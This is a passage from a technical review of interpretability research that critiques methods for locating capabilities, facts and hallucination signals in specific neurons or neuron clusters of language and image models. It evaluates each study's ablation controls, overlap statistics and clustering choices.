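Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that researchers can locate capabilities in particular neurons but cannot do the same for single facts. They took 1,000 facts, used GPT-4o to reword each prompt four times, and applied three existing methods to all five versions in GPT-J, an older open model. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" call for the same fact, so they should lead to the same neurons. On average, the neurons selected for two versions overlapped by only 37.3 percent. The overlap was 32.7 percent for a method that selects whole layers and 7.2 percent for one that selects circuits. (The paper's introduction assigns the percentages to the methods differently, but its final comparison agrees with the figures here.)

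The selected neurons also did worse than a random control. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4 percent of facts, compared with 82.6 percent for random neurons.

These results are stronger evidence against the three methods than against the idea that facts are stored in specific parts of a model. Bayazit and colleagues trained masks instead and found weights that a model needed for small collections of facts.

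Huang and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the answer to a sum such as 1 + 1 and for Python code for the same sum. They report an overlap of 15.6 percent between the two kinds of prompt, 7.3 percent among the arithmetic prompts and 8.6 percent among the coding prompts. The first figure is not comparable with the other two. It is an average over pairs of prompts, while the others count only neurons that all 1,000 prompts of one kind have in common, a count that can only shrink as the number of prompts grows. The figures therefore don't show that prompts that need the same capability have less in common than prompts that need different ones.

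Their main method looks for neurons that matter across a whole dataset. The score is an average of integrated gradients:

score = average over examples of (average of IG over the tokens of the correct answer)

They keep a neuron if

|score − mean score of all neurons| > σ × spread of the scores

with σ = 6 unless they say otherwise. (The paper gives the spread as the variance but presumably means the standard deviation, since a variance is not in the same units as a score.) Because the rule ignores the sign of the difference, the group can include neurons that lower the probability of the right answer.

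The method's consistency was tested by splitting 1,600 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset into two halves and using each half to select a group of neurons. In Llama 2 7B, the two groups overlapped by 96.42 percent. Each contained about 0.14 percent of the MLP neurons, so two random groups of that size would overlap by about 0.14 percent. Across three models and five datasets, the overlap ranged from 83.62 to 98.32 percent.

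This split-half overlap shows that the method is repeatable, but not that the neurons are responsible for mathematical ability. Any neuron that scores highly on most problems will appear in both halves, including neurons that respond to the question format or help with text in general.

Ablation should provide the missing evidence, but Llama 2 7B got none of the GSM8K problems right even before ablation, so its score could not fall. The experiment therefore could not test whether the group with the 96.42 percent figure is necessary for maths. Huang and colleagues did test the effect of these neurons on other datasets. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 2 7B's accuracy changed after they erased the neurons selected with one dataset. In "Emotion", the model identifies the emotion in a text, and in "IMDB", it judges whether a film review is positive.

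| Neurons erased | Emotion | IMDB | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with maths | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Selected with emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Selected with code | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

Erasing random groups of the same size lowered accuracy on emotion and code by only about 0.1 points, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But they are not specific to one capability, since erasing the maths neurons hurt the emotion task slightly more than erasing the emotion neurons did. The maths and emotion neurons also overlapped by 40 percent, almost as much as the neurons for the two sentiment datasets, emotion and IMDB, which overlapped by 43 percent.

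Huang and colleagues suggest that maths and emotion share neurons because both tasks require reading comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions. This explanation is reasonable and fits the smaller overlap of 13 to 15 percent between code and the other datasets. But it implies that many of the "maths" neurons have nothing to do with maths.

They also fine-tuned only the selected neurons, which were about 0.15 percent of the total. After ten passes over the training data, average accuracy on maths, emotion and code was 42.1 percent, compared with 24.4 percent when they fine-tuned the same number of randomly chosen neurons. But when they set the selected neurons' weights to zero and fine-tuned all the others, average accuracy reached 40.5 percent, so the model could learn these tasks almost as well without the selected neurons.

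The cross-dataset results again show little specificity. Fine-tuning the emotion neurons raised maths accuracy by 24 points, about as much as the 25 points from fine-tuning the maths neurons. In most of the Llama 2 7B runs, maths accuracy rose from 0 to about 25 percent and stayed there. If each problem had four answer options, a model that had learned only to pick one at random would also score about 25 percent.

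### Neurons that hinder a task

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang et al., 2026) uses a score that is less sensitive to the answer format. Suppose the options A, B, C and D each have a probability of 0.1, and a neuron doubles all four to 0.2. Ordinary integrated gradients give this neuron a positive score, although it doesn't help the model choose between the options. The paper's score is instead based on the correct letter's share of the four options' total probability. This share stays at 25 percent, so the neuron scores zero.

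The NeuronLLM method also turns each question into three versions with the options in different orders and adds up each neuron's scores. A neuron that simply pushes the model towards the letter A gains little from this, because the correct answer changes position. The method then keeps both ends of the ranking, calling the highest-scoring neurons "good" and the lowest-scoring ones "bad". It discards any neuron that is good on one example and bad on another.

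To improve the model's performance, they double the activations of the good neurons and set the bad ones to zero. To degrade it, they do the opposite. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones on four tasks, ranging from recognising names to commonsense reasoning, in models from the Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 families.

Separating the two groups is useful because a method that finds only helpful neurons misses those that hold the capability back. However, Li and colleagues select the neurons using only five examples per task. Shuffling the options removes a bias towards a letter, but the examples can still favour one answer. If all five were positive reviews, neurons that push the model towards "negative" would look bad on those examples, though the model needs them for other reviews.

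### Whether hallucination neurons exist

A language model hallucinates when it makes a claim unsupported by the facts or by the text it was given. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny number of "H-Neurons" predict and affect hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues tested this finding on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and on its medical version, MedGemma 4B.

They asked the models 2,000 each of trivia questions, biomedical questions and questions from web searches. The models answered every question ten times, and the researchers kept only questions with ten right answers or none. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, then trained a classifier to tell right answers from hallucinated ones. Like the regression that Bair and colleagues ran, the classifier used a Lasso penalty, which set most of its weights to zero. Neurons with non-zero weights counted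 as hallucination neurons. There were between two and nine of these out of 348,160 neurons, depending on the model and the questions.

These few neurons predicted hallucinations well in some cases. For Gemma, the classifier ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a correct one 97.4% of the time on biomedical questions, 81.1% on trivia and 62.8% on web questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

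The evidence that the neurons affect behaviour is weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a drop they report as statistically significant. But switching off random neurons from the same layers, as a control, lowered it to 48.2 percent, a difference of only one point. The significance test compared the model without the trivia neurons to the intact model rather than to the control.

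The direction of the effect is also odd, because switching the neurons off should have made the model more accurate if they caused hallucinations. The classifier's weights may explain this, since the selection rule also includes neurons whose activity predicts right answers. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the ablation harmed the model's general abilities, and they call this test the most important next step.

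The researchers ran three further checks on Gemma to test whether the selected neurons were the only candidates. For trivia, they used a second run that had selected ten neurons.

| Check | Trivia | Biomedical | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
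| Selected neurons that also rank highest under a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The high correlations explain the other two results. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier can drop one with little loss in performance, and small changes in the data determine which one it keeps. Huang and colleagues got far more repeatable groups by averaging scores over a dataset, which lets both neurons stay in the group.

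The final check compared the neurons selected for different kinds of questions. The trivia and biomedical groups shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron was in all three groups. Even so, the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. Many neurons therefore seem to carry information about hallucination, and the procedure picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

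Cavus and colleagues say their findings refine the original claim rather than refute it. That seems fair for predicting hallucinations, but their experiments give little reason to think that "hallucination neurons" exist in the sense of a unique group that produces hallucinations.

### The dispute over a language network

Neuroscientists locate the human brain's language network by scanning people as they read sentences and lists of non-words, then finding the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models, selecting the units whose activations best distinguished sentences from non-words. Setting these units to zero harmed the models' language performance more than zeroing an equal number of other units. The selected units' activations also predicted recordings from human brains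 better than those of random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have units specialised for language.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the damage may instead come from zeroing outlier neurons. Other researchers had found neurons with activations up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. Even storing their values less precisely can severely degrade a model. A method that looks for large activation differences may well pick up these outliers, and zeroing them would harm everything the model does, including its use of language.

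A comparison with random units does not show whether outliers cause the ablation's effect, because outliers are rare and a random group will usually contain few of them. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which applies the approach to reasoning about other people's minds and to maths, adds a second control group of the least active units, but these are even less likely to include outliers. A better test would compare the selected group with units that have similarly large activations, or repeat the ablation after removing the outliers from the selected group.

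However, the objection is indirect, because it relies on what is known about outliers in general and not on finding them among the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected. Hanna and colleagues describe these units as the ones whose activations differ "most significantly". If that refers to a significance test, which accounts for each unit's variability, a large activation would not be enough to put a unit in the group. Outliers also don't obviously explain why the selected units predict brain recordings better.

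Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network differently, by finding a circuit for each of ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, concerning grammar and word meaning, and five were functional, requiring facts or reasoning. Each circuit was a set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance on the task while the rest received activations from altered prompts.

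If the models had a single language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, only slightly higher than the 0.11 found both between two functional tasks and between a formal task and a functional one. But when they ran the circuits on other tasks, the circuits did better on tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. They conclude that the models have no unified language network in terms of overlap, though formal tasks may still share some mechanisms.

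The strongest evidence for separate groups of neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys", which need "is" and "are". They scored every MLP neuron by a method called attribution patching:

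score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the change and its response affects the answer. An activation that is very large on both prompts mostly cancels out, which reduces the outlier problem.

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their activations on the alternative prompt and tested the model on another task. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

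| Neurons replaced | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic and code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Ablating the language neurons barely affected the reasoning tasks, which suggests that general damage doesn't explain their effect on language. Shared vocabulary could also produce some of the pattern, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, and found that language separated from everything else but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. GPT-2 is an imperfect control because it also captures word meaning less well than the larger models, but a separate analysis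 of prompt similarity supported the same conclusion.

The gap in overlap between related and unrelated tasks was much wider in Han and colleagues' study than in Hanna and colleagues', possibly because Han and colleagues studied much larger models and compared individual neurons, while Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP block as one unit. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks, so some of the neurons shared by the language tasks may be neurons for grammatical number.

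The two contrasts also select for different properties. A neuron that helps the model read any English sentence would be about equally active on "the key" and "the keys", so attribution patching would tend to miss it. This may partly explain why replacing the language neurons did so little harm to reasoning, which also depends on reading the question. The contrast between sentences and non-words could pick up such a neuron, but it could equally pick up neurons that respond to familiar words or to meaning. The "language neurons" of Han and colleagues and the "language network" of AlKhamissi and colleagues may be largely different groups, and evidence that one is specific to language does not show that the other is.

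## Clustering neurons by their weights or activity

Clustering starts from the neurons rather than from a capability, and groups neurons that have similar weights or activity. These groups are often easy to label and more orderly than random groups, but there is much less evidence that they produce the capabilities they are named after.

### Three choices

To cluster neurons, researchers choose how to describe each neuron, how to measure the similarity of two descriptions, and how to divide the neurons into groups. They can describe a neuron by its weights, by its activations over many inputs, or by the inputs that activate it most. For activations, a common measure of similarity is correlation, which is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

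Suppose a researcher records the activity of six neurons on a large set of prompts. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active on sums, neurons 4 and 5 on questions about state capitals, and neuron 6 on both. The table gives invented correlations between them.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
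| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Agglomerative clustering starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Here it joins neurons 1 and 2 (correlation 0.9), adds 3 (0.8), and joins 4 and 5 (0.7). It then adds 6 to the sums group because neuron 6 has an average correlation of 0.6 with that group and 0.5 with the other. If the researcher stops merging below 0.65, there are three groups, with neuron 6 on its own. A limit of 0.55 gives two groups, and the result doesn't show that neuron 6 is also active on capitals.

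The table also doesn't show how the neurons affect the output. If neuron 3's outgoing weights were all zero, it would have no effect on any answer, but its correlations would be the same, so it would still belong to the sums group. Conversely, neurons that perform complementary parts of a task may end up in different groups because their activity differs.

### Clusters and random groups

The first thing to check about any clustering is whether its groups differ from random ones. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, using image classifiers that ranged from small networks for handwritten digits to large ones trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In convolutional networks, they counted a whole channel (one filter applied across the image) as a neuron.

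They turned each network into a graph with neurons as nodes. In one version, connection strength was the absolute value of the weight between two neurons, so no data was needed. In the other, it was the squared rank correlation between their activations. They applied spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph to find groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. Weights only link neurons in adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer are grouped together when they connect strongly to the same neighbours.

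Hod and colleagues split the clusters by layer, ablated each resulting group, and measured the drop in accuracy. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, converted its rank into a percentile p (low when the group was more important than most random ones), and computed

score = average over groups of −log p

Random groups would score 0.98 on average. A group more important than all 19 random ones contributes about 3.69 to the average, while one less important than all of them contributes about 0.03. If half the groups are at each extreme, the score is 1.86, well above chance. For this reason, the study also reports average importance, which is 1 when a typical cluster matters as much as a random group. The table shows the results for clusters computed over the whole network.

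| Network | Score, weights | Score, activity | Average importance, weights | Average importance, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Clustering found unusually many important groups in every network, but in six of the ten cases the typical cluster was no more important than a random group. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to screen for groups that deserve closer study.

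They also tested whether each cluster had a coherent role. If a cluster served one class, such as "dog", ablating it should hurt performance on that class much more than on others. This almost never happened, and in VGG-16 the damage was more evenly spread across classes than it was for random groups. There was more evidence that the neurons in a cluster responded to shared input features. When the researchers generated an image to excite a whole group as strongly as possible, clusters usually responded more strongly than random groups did.

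This second result is more informative for clusters based on weights than for clusters based on activity, because those based on weights were computed without showing the network any images. Clusters based on activity group neurons whose activations vary together, so we would expect that one image can excite them all.

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activity. The main exception was the VGG network trained on small photographs. Clustering the whole network at once gave scores for coherence with input features of 2.34 by activity and 1.46 by weights. Clustering one layer at a time gave 2.67 by activity and 1.00 by weights.

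### Similar inputs and similar effects

Two neurons can respond to the same inputs and do different things with them. Neurons 1 and 2 might both respond to sums, for instance, while one raises the logits of even numbers and the other raises those of numbers ending in 5. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call similarity in what drives neurons "upstream" and similarity in what they affect "downstream". Their simplest upstream measure for neurons i and j is the absolute covariance:

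|average over inputs of (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ) × (hⱼ − mean of hⱼ)|

where h is a neuron's activation. One of their downstream measures compares the neurons' effects on the network's outputs y:

|average over inputs of the sum over outputs of (∂y/∂hᵢ) × (∂y/∂hⱼ)|

This measure is large when small changes in the two neurons consistently push the same outputs in the same direction, or consistently in opposite directions. A second upstream measure compares how sensitive the neurons are to each pixel, and a second downstream measure uses the second derivative of the training loss. Each of the four measures can be used with or without normalisation, making eight in total.

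They applied all eight to 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. The upstream measures largely agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. This is a serious problem for the idea that a network has one natural set of neuron groups. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures also appeared in untrained networks, so it can't be evidence of anything the networks had learned.

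Lange and colleagues found that dropout made the clusters much more distinct, although they had expected it to blur them by spreading functions over many neurons. The clusters became more distinct because dropout produced groups of nearly identical neurons, so sharp clusters can indicate redundancy rather than a division of labour. This may partly explain the exception in Hod and colleagues' results, since they trained that VGG network with dropout.

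Downstream similarity seems more relevant for finding the neurons behind a capability, because a capability is defined by what the model outputs. Most recent methods nevertheless cluster neurons by activity, though some use attribution scores.

### Grouping neurons by the examples that excite them

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), a method for image classifiers, represents each neuron by the 50 image patches that activate it most. It clusters each neuron's patches before clustering the neurons, so a polysemantic neuron can belong to several groups.

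The method starts from the output neuron for a class, such as "bee", and works backwards through the layers. For each neuron, it looks for up to 16 neurons in the previous layer whose removal would most change the list of 50 patches. There are too many combinations to test, so it selects neurons by integrated gradients. It then proceeds in two steps:

1. It divides each selected neuron's patches into sets, using agglomerative clustering on the network's average activations for each patch. A neuron might have 30 patches of bees and 20 of petals.
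2. It clusters the sets from all the selected neurons. Two neurons belong to the same group if a set from one falls in the same cluster as a set from the other, so this neuron could belong to both a bee group and a petal group.

Cao and colleagues tested the selected neurons in two standard image networks. In one layer of GoogLeNet, masking them reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the selected neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. These tests support the selection by integrated gradients but don't evaluate the grouping, which was done afterwards and could not have changed the results.

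Cao and colleagues tested the groups for one class, "bee", in ResNet50. They found groups for "bee", "pink petals" and "green background", and photographs that the network had wrongly labelled as bees often activated the last two strongly. When they masked all the neurons in those groups, the network stopped predicting "bee", while masking random neurons changed little. Random neurons are a weak control, because every group consists of neurons already selected for their influence. A second test gives better evidence that the groups differ in function, though only for this class. For each group, they looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they masked that group, and these images contained the feature in the group's label.

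### Overlapping groups in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find overlapping groups in the MLP layers of language models. They record the activations of one layer's neurons on many tokens and arrange them in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices such that

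A ≈ ZY, with no negative numbers in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern of activation across the neurons. Each column of Y lists how much of each feature is present at one token. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons, and the features "Monday" and "Sunday" are the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). A token with one unit of "Monday" and none of "Sunday" has activations (2, 1, 0). The first neuron belongs to both features, while the other two each belong to one.

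The features can contain negative activations, but Y can't contain negative values, so the method can reconstruct a token's activations only by adding features. In earlier work on images, a similar restriction encouraged features that correspond to recognisable parts. The algorithm alternately updates Z and Y to reduce the squared error, and keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z so that each feature involves relatively few neurons. Multiplying a feature by the layer's output weights gives the vector it adds to the residual stream.

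Shafran and colleagues used this method to study how GPT-2 represents the days of the week. The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each feature also had some neurons of its own. The researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time, and measured how the logits of the seven days changed.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
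|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

The shared neurons promote all the days, and the exclusive ones pick out a particular day, partly by suppressing the other days. Clustering the neurons into separate groups could have found the same eight sets, but it would not have shown that "Monday" combines two of them.

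This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the neurons' activity and the output changed as predicted. But amplifying neurons shows what they can do, not whether the model needs them to predict which day follows Monday. The measurements also cover only the names of days, so the shared neurons might promote months or other words too.

Most of the features fit their labels. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then wrote sentences that did or didn't express it. Over 75 percent of the features matched the activations on sentences that expressed their label more closely than the activations on sentences that didn't. Amplifying the features steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards the labelled concepts more effectively than units from sparse autoencoders did. A language model also judged the steered text, but its scores agreed well with human ratings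 on a sample of 50.

### Giving every neuron one group

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's basic modules remain undiscovered when neuron groups overlap. Their method, ULCMOD, simultaneously divides all of a language model's neurons into K sets and the input samples into K sets. Each module pairs one set of neurons with one set of samples, and no neuron or sample belongs to more than one module.

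They standardise each neuron's activations, so that naturally active neurons don't dominate, and average the absolute values over the tokens of each sample. The method then looks for the division that maximises

(average activation of neurons on samples in their own module) × balance

where

balance = K / (sum over modules of 1 / (number of neurons × number of samples))

The second factor prevents the method from putting nearly everything into one module. For example, with six neurons and ten samples, two modules of three neurons and five samples each have a balance of 2 / (1/15 + 1/15) = 15. If one module has five neurons and nine samples and the other has one of each, the balance falls to 2 / (1/45 + 1) = 1.96.

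The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It goes through the neurons one by one, moving each to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same with the samples, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. It can stop at a division that no single move improves, even if a much better division exists.

Yu and colleagues tested ULCMOD on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using samples from seven categories such as maths, coding and translation. They also measured how well a simple classifier could identify a sample's category from each module's average activity. The table compares ULCMOD with the best of five standard clustering methods on the largest model.

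| Modules (K) | Objective, ULCMOD (millions) | Objective, best other | Accuracy, ULCMOD | Accuracy, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The higher objective shows only that the algorithm works as designed, since the other methods were not built to maximise it. The accuracies are a fairer comparison, and ULCMOD's lead there is consistent but mostly small. They show that different kinds of text activate different sets of neurons. But a classifier can recognise maths problems from neurons that respond to digits, whether or not those neurons help solve the problems. The main experiments don't ablate any modules, so they can't distinguish neurons that help solve a problem from neurons that only respond to its text.

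They also don't show that the modules are decoupled in the model, because the method would assign each neuron to exactly one module even if every neuron had several functions. Yu and colleagues describe this rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function, and suggest using activations afterwards to find its other functions. The balance factor also favours modules of similar size, so a capability that depends on only a few hundred neurons, such as subject–verb agreement in Arora and colleagues' study, is unlikely to get its own module.

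### How many groups there are

At K = 10, Yu and colleagues found a module they labelled "Algorithmic Programming". At K = 20, they found several narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions. Shafran and colleagues saw narrow groups merge into broader ones in GPT-2 Small when they factorized its features again with smaller numbers of features. Single days merged into parts of the week, and then into "day of week". Some of this is unavoidable, because any method set to produce fewer groups has to make broader ones, but it is more interesting that the broader groups still made sense.

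These results suggest that the right number of groups, K, depends on how detailed a description of the model one wants. ULCMOD's objective can't determine K, because its balance factor shrinks roughly with the square of K and so favours small values. NeurFlow chooses the number of patch sets for each neuron with the silhouette score, which is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

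Lange and colleagues let the number emerge from the clustering by maximising a quantity called modularity:

(share of all similarity that lies within groups) − (share expected by chance)

Their method rarely found more than six clusters in a layer of 64 neurons. However, the choice of expected share can change which neurons are grouped together. In the example with six neurons, treating −0.1 as 0.1, modularity is 0.11 when neuron 6 joins the sums group but 0.13 when it joins the capitals group. Neuron 6 is more similar to the sums neurons, but those neurons have higher total similarity, so the formula sets a higher expected similarity between them and neuron 6. Agglomerative clustering and modularity therefore put neuron 6 in different groups when applied to the same table.

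Hod and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at 16 for smaller networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They got similar results when they repeated some of the smaller experiments with 8 and 12 clusters, but this doesn't show that the same neurons stayed together.

### Ablating a whole cluster

If a capability is spread over many neurons that each contribute a little, ablating a whole cluster might disrupt it more reliably than ablating the highest-ranked neurons. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra designed a test of this idea in GPT-2 Large (*NEAT*, 2025). They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful comments to get a "concept vector", then fed this vector back into the model as if it were an input token.

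To rank single neurons, they switched each one off and added up the resulting changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words. To form clusters, they recorded each neuron's activation on the concept vector and applied k-means, which divides items into k groups around their averages. They ranked the clusters by the average effect of their members, switched off every neuron in the top cluster, and repeated the test for different values of k.

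This design makes it hard to learn much about clusters. It describes each neuron by a single number, so k-means divides the range of activations into bands, and two neurons with an activation of 1.5 are put in the same cluster even if they have nothing else in common. GPT-2 Large also has 184,320 MLP neurons, so with k = 100 the average cluster would contain over 1,800, far more than the ten top-ranked neurons that Kavuri and colleagues switched off. A fair test would compare the cluster with an equal number of top-ranked neurons, and with random neurons from the same layers.

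Switching off the ten top-ranked neurons reduced the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences to about 0.0005 percent, which is lower than the 0.002 percent expected from choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. This large effect may therefore have little to do with hate speech in particular, and finding out would require a test on ordinary sentences.

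## Grouping neurons that influence the same predictions

A cluster of neurons with similar activity may contain many that have no effect on the model's answers. Attribution scores identify neurons that do have an effect, but ranking neurons by score doesn't group them. Some recent studies therefore cluster neurons by attribution to group those that influence the same predictions. They then ablate either the group or the neurons around it, as in a sub-network contrast.

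### Automating the Dallas groups

Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons behind "Austin" into groups by hand. They later automated this step in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For every prompt, ADAG computes how much each prompt token contributes to each neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the most likely next tokens. The method thus uses both upstream and downstream similarity, two measures that largely disagreed in Lange and colleagues' small networks.

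The similarity of two neurons on a prompt is

2ab / (a + b)

where a is the cosine similarity of their input lists and b is the cosine similarity of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated, and ADAG replaces negative values with 0. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (a = 0.9), but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other mainly raises that of "Texas" (b = 0.1). Their similarity is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and applies spectral clustering, with the number of clusters chosen by the researcher.

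Arora and colleagues divided the neurons that influenced the model's answers to 50 questions about capitals into 64 clusters, and language models wrote a label for each cluster. On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting the cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Most other clusters had little effect on their own.

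The labels came from attribution data, not from the ablations, so the ablations are a fair test of the labels. But the ablations test only whether the neurons are necessary, and the whole analysis depends on someone having written questions about capitals.

### Linking neurons across ten million prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, dropped this requirement. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt they scored every MLP neuron at the last token position:

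score = |activation × gradient of log p(ŷ)|

Here ŷ is the model's most probable next token, and p(ŷ) is its probability. The score uses the model's own prediction, so the prompts don't need correct answers. Because the score takes an absolute value, a neuron can score highly by either supporting or opposing the prediction.

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 neurons out of about 430,000. They left out the last two layers because influence there was spread over more neurons. They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared in the same list.

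Raw counts would mostly link neurons that appear in many lists, so the researchers converted each count to a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. A simple version is

z = (observed count − expected count) / √(expected count)

Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if they appeared together at least five times with a z-score of at least 8. If two neurons each appear in the lists for 10,000 of the 10 million prompts, they would appear together about 10 times by chance. If they appear together 60 times, the z-score is about 16. Two neurons that each appear a million times would share about 100,000 prompts by chance, so a count of 101,000 gives a z-score of only about 3.

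They used the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups, which they call communities. The algorithm looks for the division that maximises

sum over all pairs in the same community of (z-score of the pair − γ)

where γ, the resolution, is the price of putting two neurons together. Suppose the z-scores between three neurons are 300 for A and B, 150 for A and C, and 90 for B and C. At γ = 64, all three form a community. At γ = 128, C drops out because its average link to the others is only 120. At γ = 512, every neuron is on its own.

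No single resolution suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at γ = 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the lists of more than a fifth of all prompts.

### Three tests for each community

A community is only a candidate until ablation shows that it matters. Shilov and colleagues tested communities on another 10 million prompts from the same sources. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities p and the probabilities q after an ablation:

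KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

The KL divergence is 0 when the model's predictions don't change. With natural logarithms, if the model was originally certain of a token, a KL of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 0.50, and a KL of 0.2 means that it has fallen to about 0.82.

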